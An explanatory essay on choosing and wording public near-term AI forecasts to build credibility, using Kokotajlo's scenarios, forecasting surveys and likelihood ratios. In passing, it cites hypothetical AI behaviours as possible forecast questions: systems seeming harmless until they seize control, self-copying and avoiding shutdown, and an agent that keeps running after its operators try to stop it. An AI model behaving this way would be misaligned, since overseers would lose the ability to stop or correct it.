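# Choosing which near-term AI forecasts to stake public credibility on

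## What it means to stake credibility on a forecast

Staking credibility on a forecast means publishing a prediction that will be proved right or wrong within months or a few years, stating it clearly enough for opponents to check, and accepting that the result will help or hurt one's reputation. This has become a deliberate strategy among people who warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do great harm. They publish dated predictions of what AI systems will be able to do. Some say beforehand which observations would change their minds, and some bet money against people who disagree. They want a public record that a stranger can check without first deciding who is right about AI.

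The best-known person to stake credibility on AI forecasts is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. His *What 2026 looks like* (2021) sketched five years of AI progress, year by year. Its accuracy helped attract an audience for *AI 2027* (2025), a far more alarming scenario that he wrote with Scott Alexander and three others.

### The case for a record made in advance

Suppose an AI company discloses on a Monday that its newest system now does most of the work of building its successor, and a minister has until Friday to decide whether to demand a halt. Her advisers disagree, and she does not have time to work through hundreds of pages of technical arguments that rest on disputed extrapolations. But she can ask which advisers predicted the earlier steps. She can check their answers only if they wrote down their forecasts long before, since anyone can claim afterward to have foreseen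 an event. She also needs a good number of forecasts from each adviser, because someone who answers three yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has a one in eight chance of getting all three right.

People already behave a little like the minister. In late 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, issued a report from inside the AI company Anthropic, and many readers revised their expectations. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz picked out two prominent reactions, one from Kokotajlo's group and one from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He chides readers who waited for METR before believing what the companies had been reporting for months, and writes that "Past predictive failures are not what is important." He is surely right for someone who follows the field daily, because fresh evidence about the next system outweighs anybody's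 score on the last one. But the strategy is for the minister, who doesn't follow the field that closely.

### Terms

A *resolvable forecast* is a prediction with a date and a stated test, so that people who disagree about AI would still agree on whether it came true. "AI will transform mathematics" has neither. In August 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd made a resolvable forecast when he estimated that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Todd (2026) reports that the score had already reached 94% by September 2026, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

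Forecasters use a *probability*, a number between 0 and 1 (or a percentage), to state how likely they think an event is. Todd gave a 7% chance to AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, by December 2027. An AI solution to one of those problems appeared in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to validate it formally. One such surprise does not show that a forecaster is unreliable, because events with a 7% chance do sometimes happen, but repeated surprises count against the forecaster.

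*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 80% to each of ten claims about next year's AI models, about eight should come true. A *track record* is the whole set of a forecaster's resolved forecasts, including misses, with the probabilities given at the time. Todd's tally of his formal AI forecasts is a small example. Three outcomes fell inside his stated ranges, and he missed on two, both times because he expected slower progress than occurred.

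A forecast of when an event will happen can give the *mode*, which is the single most likely date, or the *median*, which is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The two differ when a forecaster thinks the event may come soon but may also take very long. For example, someone who expects AI to automate all programming might give 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, with the remaining 45% spread thinly over the decades after. Her mode is 2027, but her median is 2029, because her probabilities add up to only 45% by the end of 2028 and pass 50% during 2029. She can honestly write a story in which the event happens in 2027 while thinking it probably won't have happened by the end of that year.

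### Near events and eventual catastrophe

Most of the predictions that matter most to people who warn about AI can't be usefully resolved. According to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, in *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* (2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance of superintelligence (AI better than people at everything) by 2029 at around 50%, and the chance that the present course ends in a catastrophe such as human extinction at around 70%. Anyone can check the 2029 claim when the date arrives, given an agreed test for superintelligence, but the catastrophe claim has no date. If it comes true, scoring it will be of no use to anyone, and as long as it hasn't, its defenders can say that it hasn't happened yet. The claim also applies only to the present course, so if governments heed the warning and change course, nobody will learn whether the 70% was sound.

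The forecaster therefore offers a record on near events, such as progress in chatbots, as a reason to believe the claim about catastrophe. This argument is weak because skill on one kind of question may not carry over to another, and the available evidence is not reassuring. Todd found that superforecasters, the people with the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that such systems did significantly worse on conditional questions (if this happens, how likely is that?) when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Kokotajlo's 70% is also a conditional forecast. The analogy between software and a human forecaster is loose, but it suggests that a good record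 on near events should raise trust in the larger claim by much less than it would if skill transferred fully.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

*What 2026 looks like*, the essay that made Kokotajlo's name, appeared in August 2021 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. He was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and later recalled working on the essay half time for about two months. He wrote a history of 2022, then took it as given and wrote 2023, and continued in this way year by year. He expected reality to diverge from the story quickly, and he challenged anyone who wanted to hold that against him to produce an equally detailed and more accurate story of their own from 2021.

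In his account, chatbots in 2022 are fun but shallow, and excitement builds. By 2023 the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and their revenue covers that in about a year. In 2024 companies refine their models but build nothing substantially bigger, and the excitement fades. That year the chip shortage also eases, the United States and China fight over chips with export controls, and AI-driven propaganda spreads. In 2025 AI matches human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. Engineers also get better answers by letting models run longer in "bureaucracies", his word for groups of model calls that divide up a task and check one another. The AI assistant finally arrives in 2026. By then hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, economic growth has not accelerated, and the internet has split into ideological territories with separate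 software.

In the most systematic check, *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), Jonny Spicer took 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 from the text and graded each for correctness, from 0 to 2, and difficulty, from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on).

| Spicer's verdict | For 2022 | For 2023 | For 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
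| Partly right or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Predictions graded | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

More than half of the predictions were plainly right, though the share fell from seven in nine for 2022 to seven in sixteen for 2024. Spicer considered the revenue claim among the most impressive, along with the estimate that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5×10^25 arithmetic operations. (A commenter pointed to Grok-2, trained that year with about 3×10^25.) The worst misses were the predictions that excitement would fade and that the chip shortage would ease. All the wrong predictions had a difficulty of at least 3, so Kokotajlo had not missed any easy ones. Spicer's impression was that technical predictions did better than those about society, and that Kokotajlo had underestimated the technology.

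This is good but modest evidence. Spicer spent roughly an hour on the grading and went mostly by intuition. He changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had not reviewed every item and who soon afterwards appeared as a co-author of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo had attached no probabilities to the story's events, so readers can count hits but not measure calibration. Some of the predictions are also too vague for graders to agree on. Spicer listed the absence of substantially bigger models in 2024 among the best predictions. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) suggested to Kokotajlo that the same prediction was a miss, since companies did train some bigger models that year, and he agreed. He also told her that he had probably been too optimistic about chip factories but had written too few numbers for anyone to judge how wrong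 he was.

Other misses are easier to agree on. Export controls and an AI that played Diplomacy at a human level both arrived in late 2022, well before he predicted. The flood of propaganda and the partitioned internet that take up much of his account of 2026 came nowhere near the scale he described. He was also too cautious in places, such as on the number of chatbot users, which he told Collier is now in the billions.

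A forecaster's public record covers only the forecasts they published. When Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like*, his median estimate for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) was about 2029, and in his unfinished draft for 2027, AI takes over from humans. He explained in a later comment under the essay that he left that part out because he found it difficult and confusing to write. He also suspected that many readers who expected AGI to be decades away had agreed with the story without noticing where it was heading. The published part, which readers can now score, contains no catastrophe.

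Collier asked him how far the essay's success should move her towards trusting his later work. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either", he answered. He explained that the 2021 essay had to get a handful of technical transitions right, from models that predict text to chatbots, then to models that reason in writing, then to agents that act on their own. *AI 2027* covers fewer years but more transitions, among them AI systems that speed up AI research itself, and each added layer of speculation makes the forecast less likely to be right. Collier replied that she grows more sceptical the further a prediction departs from anything in human history. He objected that people disagree about which historical trend to extend, and that economists who rule out growth above 10% a year would have ruled out the Industrial Revolution too. Neither changed the other's mind much, but past forecasts had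 some effect on Collier, who calls herself a sensible moderate by instinct. She conceded that the bullish futurists have had the better record on AI so far and that this makes her nervous.

Neither of them pressed selection as a reason for caution. People reread the 2021 essay in 2026 because its forecasts turned out well, and nobody reviews the essays that were forgotten. Kokotajlo partly grants this in Jasmine Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025), where he guesses that dozens of people could have written something as accurate had they not been busy building AI or trying to make it safe. His defence is that they did not write it, which is a fair answer to rivals who kept quiet. But it leaves open how much of the essay's accuracy was skill and how much was luck, the word he used to Collier about the exact years.

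### From the essay to *AI 2027*

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo in 2022. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Alexander presents the job as a result of the essay, which he says others had noticed too. The timing fits, but no account from OpenAI confirms the cause. The job also interrupted Kokotajlo's public forecasting record, because as an employee he could say little publicly about where AI was going. Fortune (2024) reported that he quit in April 2024. He then founded the AI Futures Project to write the essay's sequel.

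The essay's part in what followed is better documented. Alexander, whose blog has a large readership, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that he was excited about the sequel because the first essay had been almost exactly right, and he volunteered to rewrite the draft in a livelier style. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite the essay on the opening page of *AI 2027* as a reason to take them seriously, while granting that it got many things wrong. Sun told Kokotajlo that the essay was part of why he had the credibility to publish the scenario at all. Six weeks after publication, Kokotajlo was explaining the scenario to a New York Times columnist in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). It also helped that he was a former insider who had left OpenAI in a public quarrel and put about $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign a confidentiality agreement.

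Kokotajlo estimates that *AI 2027* took the equivalent of five people working full time for more than half a year, far more work than its predecessor. The team wrote the story one period at a time, scrapped the finished draft and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies, and took comments from more than 100 people. In the story, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. During 2027 they become good enough at programming to accelerate AI research, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which the developers slow down. The team included many checkable numbers so that they could grade the forecast later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put actual progress at about 65% of the predicted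 pace, a figure since revised to about 75%.

The year in the title was Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication his median had moved to 2028 and his co-authors' were mostly later, but they kept 2027 because it was still his mode. Much of the detail was never a serious prediction. Lifland explained on the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they tried to get the most important points right but had to fill in specifics they knew were unlikely. In the story, JD Vance wins the 2028 presidential election, but Kokotajlo told Sun that they were not confident Vance would even run. Kokotajlo put the chance of the whole scenario coming true as written at extremely small. That is expected when a scenario makes many claims, since twenty independent claims that are each 80% likely have about a 1% chance of all coming true, even though about sixteen of them should. Readers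 cannot easily tell which claims in the story the authors would stake their credibility on.

Kokotajlo told Sun there would be "a mess" in 2027, because a lot of people would criticise the authors for whatever they had got wrong. Listeners who lump all warnings about AI together may also blame people who never made the forecast. Kokotajlo also worries that AI companies will put *AI 2027* in their pitches to investors and use the money to go faster, which would help bring about the dangerous capability it forecasts. He said this worry keeps him up at night a bit.

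## Choosing the questions to forecast

A forecaster can publish a short list of questions to be judged on, so that readers don't have to guess which forecasts count, as they did with *AI 2027*. A question belongs on the list if people with rival views of AI give it clearly different probabilities, if it resolves early enough to affect a decision, and if the answer bears on the danger the forecaster is warning about. The forecaster also needs an edge on the question, meaning knowledge or skill that readers can't easily get elsewhere.

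Few questions do well on every criterion. The question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 directly concerns the danger, but it resolves far too late to build credibility now. A question about whether a new model will set a record on a coding test by June resolves soon, but nearly everyone expects it to happen, so a correct forecast earns little credibility. Forecasters usually have to choose which weakness to accept.

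### What a correct forecast is worth

Suppose a listener assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two views of AI. The fast view is that AI systems will do most AI research within a few years, and the slow view is that this is decades away. An advocate of the fast view wants to persuade her and is considering two events to forecast. Event A has a probability of 0.9 if the fast view is right and 0.8 if the slow view is right. For Event B, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1.

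The listener can imagine 200 possible futures, 100 for each view. A happens in 90 of the fast futures and 80 of the slow ones. If she sees A happen, she is in one of those 170 futures, 90 of which are fast, so her belief in the fast view should rise to 90/170, or 53%. If A doesn't happen, she is in one of the other 30, 10 of which are fast, so her belief should fall to 10/30, or 33%. The same steps work for B.

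| | Event A | Event B |
|---|---|---|
| Fast futures in which it happens | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Slow futures in which it happens | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Belief in the fast view if it happens | 90/170 = 53% | 60/70 = 86% |
| Belief in the fast view if it does not | 10/30 = 33% | 40/130 = 31% |

Even the slow view makes A likely, so A's success raises the listener's confidence by only 3 points, while its failure lowers it by 17. B raises her confidence by 36 points if it succeeds and lowers it by 19 if it fails. Choosing A over B therefore gives up most of the possible gain and barely reduces the possible loss.

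The reason is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable an outcome is if one view is right than if the rival view is. The ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, when A happens and 0.6/0.1, or 6, when B happens. The listener multiplies her odds by this number, so odds of 1 to 1 become 6 to 1 after B, which is the 86% above.

The advocate will be wrong more often if she forecasts B than if she forecasts A. Even if she is right about AI, B has a 40% chance of not happening. B is still the better choice on average. If the fast view is right, forecasting B leaves the listener about 64% confident in that view on average, compared with about 51% for A. But this assumes that the advocate published her 60% and that the listener remembers it. If she said flatly that B would happen, she claimed more than she believes and will look worse than she should when it doesn't.

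The advocate also needs the rival's probability for the calculation, but she shouldn't estimate it herself, since it is easy to credit opponents with a sillier view than they hold. It is much better if an opponent has gone on record. Todd gives the example of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who in July 2025 was one of the few people to predict the kind of progress that AI has since made on open problems in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called the forecast "pure fantasy", which meant that Schmidt gained far more credibility when it came true.

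A count of hits doesn't show how likely other people thought each event was. The State of AI Report, an investor's annual review of the field, ends each year with about ten predictions, and it has graded 69 of them as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% hit rate would be excellent if other people had given those events a 10% chance, but very poor if they had given them 90%.

Two forecasters can both miss and still leave the listener better informed. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament for 169 subject experts and superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July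 2025. The likelihood ratio is 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7, so a listener who had trusted the two groups equally should now favour the experts by nearly four to one. Had AI failed, her trust in the experts would have moved only from 50% to 48%.

### Timing, relevance and edge

A minister who has to decide by Friday can't use a question that resolves in 2030, let alone one about eventual catastrophe. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere considers some ways around this and finds none of them satisfactory. A forecaster can use a nearer event as a proxy, but proxies have their own problems. She can instead forecast what another group will believe in a year, but that adds a layer of indirection.

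The Forecasting Research Institute uses a related method with its standing panel of experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how the institute asked the panel in 2026 to forecast AI's effect on society by 2040, which members had first done in the summer of 2025. Repeating the question shows which way informed opinion is moving, though that opinion may be wrong.

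For questions that resolve within a couple of years, the choice of date seems to matter less for accuracy than one might expect. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus and found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years out did worse than those less than a year out. The reason to choose near dates is that the forecaster builds a track record sooner.

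Some people who fear AI expect AI systems to look harmless until the moment they seize control. Sempere points out that nobody can falsify this view before then, and that its holders often lack opinions about the next few years that are strong enough to bet on. They have no event like B, because they and their rivals expect much the same thing in the meantime. Their argument may still be correct, but a forecasting record can do little to support it.

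The hardest part of choosing questions is making them relevant to the danger. The organisers of the 2022 tournament had hoped that accuracy on near-term events would show whose views on human extinction to trust. On the 38 questions that have resolved, the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to win trust on catastrophic risks through short-term forecasts, though many of the 38 questions were about things like the price of hydrogen and had nothing to do with AI.

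Better questions may exist. For *Conditional Trees*, another project of the same institute, researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters about which near-term events would change their minds about AI risk, then turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how the answer to each question would change the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. On this measure, the average question due in 2030 was nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The result is encouraging, but it rests on eight people's guesses about how they would react, which nobody has yet compared with their actual reactions.

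One good question comes from *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, for which the institute brought together people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger. The question was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would take a real demonstration seriously. The worried group would relax somewhat if years of progress went by without one. A question is fair as well as informative when both sides have something to lose, as they did here. However, the two sides' best questions mostly differed. The worried group cared most about whether research on controlling AI was working, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm. An advocate should therefore choose questions whose answers would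 change her listeners' minds, even if she finds other questions more informative.

For at least half of each group, the best question the researchers found was 5–10% as informative as knowing for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe. That is a lot for one question about the next few years, but it leaves most of the disagreement unresolved.

To have an edge, forecasters now have to compete with software. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best forecasting bots by only 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, a gap that could easily be luck. The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The best individuals still have something to offer, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot. But general-purpose chatbots are only about six months behind the specialised bots,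 according to Astral Codex Ten, so the minister will soon be able to get a first-rate forecast on an ordinary question from the assistant on her phone. An advocate whose forecast only matches the assistant's tells her nothing new. Advocates would be sensible to record a leading bot's probability on the day of publication, so that readers can later see what the human added.

People are more likely to have an edge on subjects they know unusually well. Sempere cites the writer Dan Luu's review of past futurists, in which the more accurate ones knew the fields they wrote about deeply and learned from their errors, while the poor ones applied a few big ideas to everything.

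### A year of forecasts by 421 people

The best recent evidence on which AI questions people can predict comes from a survey run by AI Digest, a publication that explains AI progress. Beginning in December 2024, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most followed AI Digest, and many worked in AI but had not done so for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project.

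| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (expert human score = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: problems from cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
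| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| OpenAI raises its risk level for cybersecurity | Low | 60% | Yes, to medium |
| OpenAI raises its risk level for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Medium | 30% | Yes, to high |
| OpenAI raises its risk level for persuasion | Medium | 40% | None: OpenAI dropped the category |
| OpenAI raises its risk level for model autonomy | Low | 65% | Yes, to medium |
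| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters did well on most benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI systems. They had some help, because OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, shortly after the survey opened. The announcement raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. People who answered that question before the announcement guessed too low, and those who answered after it guessed slightly too high.

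Respondents did worst on revenue. They could add a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer, and 87% of those ranges did for SWE-bench Verified, but only 58% did for revenue. Part of the error came from the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included an old number for OpenAI. The true figure at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew nearly fivefold. Even tripling from the right baseline would have given only $19.2 billion.

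On Cybench, many respondents thought that companies would be reluctant to report high scores on tests of dangerous abilities, since that would invite scrutiny, but the companies reported them anyway. Respondents also doubted that AI could give much help to a novice trying to make a biological or chemical weapon, but by the end of 2025 OpenAI had concluded that its models might. The public worried less than expected, and the surge of concern over jobs that some respondents had predicted didn't come that year.

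The organisers picked some questions because people disagree about them. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) explains that RE-Bench bears on how much AI will speed up AI research, a typical point of dispute between people who expect progress to accelerate and people who expect it to slow. The results did not clearly favour either side, although one would hope that questions chosen this way would. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and the other half expected it later. The second group scored slightly better on the benchmarks related to AI research, but the difference was well within what chance would produce (p = 0.39).

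Benchmark questions call for caution because two people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about what follows. Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. A crucial disagreement between them is how much benchmark scores reveal about real usefulness, and no score will settle it. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* is right to call it naive to infer from the accurate benchmark forecasts that human-level AI is on track for 2030, because the people who expected it later had forecast the benchmarks just as well.

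Few outright sceptics took part, so the result doesn't show that they were right. Nine in ten respondents expected human-level AI by 2040, which makes even the "long" timelines in this comparison short by most people's standards.

The survey did help some individuals. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st of 413 ranked forecasters, and eighth of the 138 who answered before o3. Thomas Larsen, another author of *AI 2027*, came 16th. They and their colleague Jonas Vollmer, who came 10th, did particularly well on Cybench and on public concern, and Kokotajlo and Larsen did worst on RE-Bench, where they expected too much. These are good results from people whom critics accuse of exaggeration, although Lifland, their colleague, was in charge of deciding the outcomes and choosing the scoring method. (For that reason he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard.)

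Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third among 421 forecasters. In a review of her answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she found that her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark and far too low on revenue, which she had put at about $17 billion. If someone who ranked that high was so far off on revenue, hardly anyone had an edge in forecasting it.

### Where the experts were too slow

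The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, LEAP, covers a wider range of opinion. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* as 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who answer new questions every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer too.

LEAP's forecasts of AI capabilities have been too low. The median expert predicted that AI would solve 14% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard test of competitive programming, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. Todd, a panel member, forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average, but now puts the best score at the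 end of 2025 at 53%.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind. The LEAP experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve one by 2040. An apparent solution to such a problem came in September 2026, well over a decade before either date.

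LEAP members also underestimated METR's *time horizon*, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that an AI system completes at a given success rate. Most predicted that AI would manage three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd had predicted six hours and appears to be on course. Revenue again exceeded forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies were at $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* was too low, forecasting $38 billion for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

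The panel and Todd correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on economic growth or employment by now. Todd takes the possibility of AGI by 2030 seriously, but he too had written that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. As with event A, people on both sides gave this outcome a high probability, so neither side gains much credibility from it. It counts only against people who had predicted mass unemployment by 2026.

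Todd's explanation of his own errors can help forecasters choose their numbers. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he didn't know whether the new pace would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend held. He also came to think he had misread benchmark scores. When AI is improving steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so a score that looks negligible can become respectable within a year.

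The leaders of AI companies were the main exception to the pattern, and Todd finds them only a little too optimistic. Things they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen months. Because they see their own unreleased systems, an outsider will struggle to predict the next model's abilities better than they do. But an outsider can use their statements as a starting point and add some delay.

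### Did danger arrive before capability?

*AI 2027 Tracker*, published on LessWrong by an independent observer in April 2026, checks 53 predictions from the AI 2027 scenario. By the author's count, 27 had come true, were ahead of schedule or were on track. Another 13 were showing early signs of coming true, 9 were not yet testable and 4 were behind. The author's main finding was that developments in safety, security and government were coming earlier than predicted, while gains in raw capability were coming later. The scenario predicted a best SWE-bench score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. It also predicted that a fictional model called Agent-2 would become a formidable hacker in early 2027. About a year before that date, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws on its own.

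The finding is interesting but shaky. Finding software flaws is itself a capability, so one could equally conclude that AI became good at hacking sooner than the authors expected. The project's author writes that most capability predictions are running late, which seems inconsistent with only 4 of 53 marked "behind". AI agents collect the evidence, the author alone approves each verdict, and one stated aim of the project is to create a sense of urgency. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, also noticed an "unnerving number of parallels" between the scenario and events, but its reviewer admitted having no way to measure how many of a story's details came true.

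Still, the AI Digest survey supports the same conclusion. Forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench more than on any other benchmark in the survey, and they gave only a 30% chance to the rise in OpenAI's risk level for weapons, which happened. These are few cases, but they suggest that forecasters have been slowest to expect the abilities that could do the most harm. If so, someone warning about AI who knows cybersecurity or biology well could find questions in those fields that are relevant to the danger and on which most people's forecasts are still too low.

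### Capability, revenue, government action and incidents

Capability forecasts are the easiest to make because data is plentiful and they resolve quickly. Prieto found that forecasters were already underestimating benchmark progress in the years before ChatGPT. But a benchmark may become unusable before the forecast resolves, and publishing the forecast may advertise progress the forecaster fears. The deeper problem is that forecasters need tasks that are easy to specify, which Cotra suspects are also easier for AI. A record built on these tasks may show rapid progress while the messy work of ordinary jobs hardly changes.

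Cotra's forecasts for 2026 suggest a partial remedy. She named two tasks in each of five fields, one that she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one at 20%. She scored them in August, with help from AI models, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Several AI systems had got perfect scores at the Mathematical Olympiad. AI had also proved new theorems, though it was unclear whether it could write them up well enough for a leading journal. But no AI had organised a wedding for 100 guests, and she wasn't sure that one could organise a child's birthday party. She judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster overall than she had predicted. Because she had included the wedding, readers can see that progress was uneven, and sceptics can't complain that she picked only the tasks that suited her.

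One advantage of forecasting revenue is that people who dismiss benchmarks find it harder to dismiss paying customers. In early 2025, a forecast of $30 billion by the end of the year would have been close to event B, since even enthusiasts expected half that. Anyone who makes such a forecast now may find that everyone else has adjusted their expectations. Todd suspects that his own forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion for the leading companies, will prove too high. Economic forecasts in Prieto's older data were also slightly too high, so forecasts can err in either direction. Revenue is also only loosely connected to danger, because a company can earn a lot from a harmless product.

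Forecasts of government action bear on whether anyone will deal with the danger, but they are poor evidence about AI itself. A government may restrict a harmless model or leave a dangerous one alone, depending on elections and lobbying. An expert on AI has no obvious edge on such questions, and an advocate who campaigns for a law while forecasting its passage invites suspicion of both the campaign and the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes a reasonably clear question of this kind, about when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts from Metaculus and FLI* describes a less clear one, from a workshop of about 20 people. The five or six participants assigned to each question thought "meaningful" American action before 2027 unlikely, though less so if an AI incident came first. By "meaningful"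 they meant action that reduces existential risk by more than a trivial amount, and people who disagree about the risk will never agree on whether that has happened.

Incidents, such as an AI system carrying out a large cyberattack or escaping its developers' control, come closest to the danger, and they are what the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration said would change their minds. But serious incidents are rare, which distorts forecasters' track records. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a pandemic or similar catastrophe each year. On average one happens every 50 years, and until one does, a forecaster who says 2% looks slightly worse than one who says zero. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that always predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

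Some scoring rules hardly correct this even after the catastrophe. Suppose each forecaster's yearly penalty is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the catastrophe happens, 0 if not). Over 49 quiet years, the forecaster who says 2% is penalized about 0.02 in total, and the one who says zero isn't penalized at all. When the catastrophe comes in the fiftieth year, their penalties are 0.96 and 1. The totals are then 0.98 and 1, so the forecaster who said 2% wins by a margin most listeners would overlook. A likelihood ratio separates the two much more sharply, because the forecaster who said zero had declared the event impossible and its occurrence refutes that.

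People who warn about AI risks can still publish small probabilities. For 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated and a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control. She did so partly because some people assume that anyone worried about AI must expect it to kill everyone at any moment, and a published 0.5% makes that hard to believe. Small probabilities also do little harm to a forecaster's credibility when nothing happens. Suppose a warner gives an incident a 10% chance, a sceptic gives it 1%, and a listener starts out 50% confident that the warner is the one who is right. The listener's confidence in the warner should rise to 91% if the incident happens and fall only to 48% if it doesn't.

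Even by the warner's own estimate, there is a 90% chance that nothing happens, in which case the listener barely changes their mind. Several such questions together work better. Suppose the warner gives each of ten different incidents a 10% chance, and the sceptic gives each 1%. If the incidents are independent, the warner's probability that at least one happens is 65% and the sceptic's is about 10%, which makes the combined forecast very like event B. Real incidents are not independent, because the same weakness in AI systems or the same careless company could cause several of them, so the warner's probability of at least one should be lower than 65%. She can reduce this problem by choosing incidents with different causes, such as a theft of a model's code, a fraud against a bank and an AI agent that keeps running after its operators try to stop it.

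## Wording a forecast so that it can be settled

It would be alarming if an AI agent kept running after its operators tried to stop it, but a forecast worded that way could lead to a dispute over whether it came true. Suppose the agent carries on for four seconds while it saves a file, or ignores the command during a laboratory test designed to provoke this behavior. Some people will say the forecast came true, others will say it obviously didn't, and both may be sincere. The forecaster should decide in writing how such cases count beforehand, while nobody knows which answer will help her.

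A forecast that opponents can check needs six parts: an *event*; a *threshold*, which is how much of the event is enough; a *date*; a *probability*; a *source* whose figures or judgement will settle the forecast; and a *fallback rule* in case that source changes its methods, stops publishing or disappears. All of these except the probability belong to the *resolution criteria*, the written rule for deciding whether the forecast came true.

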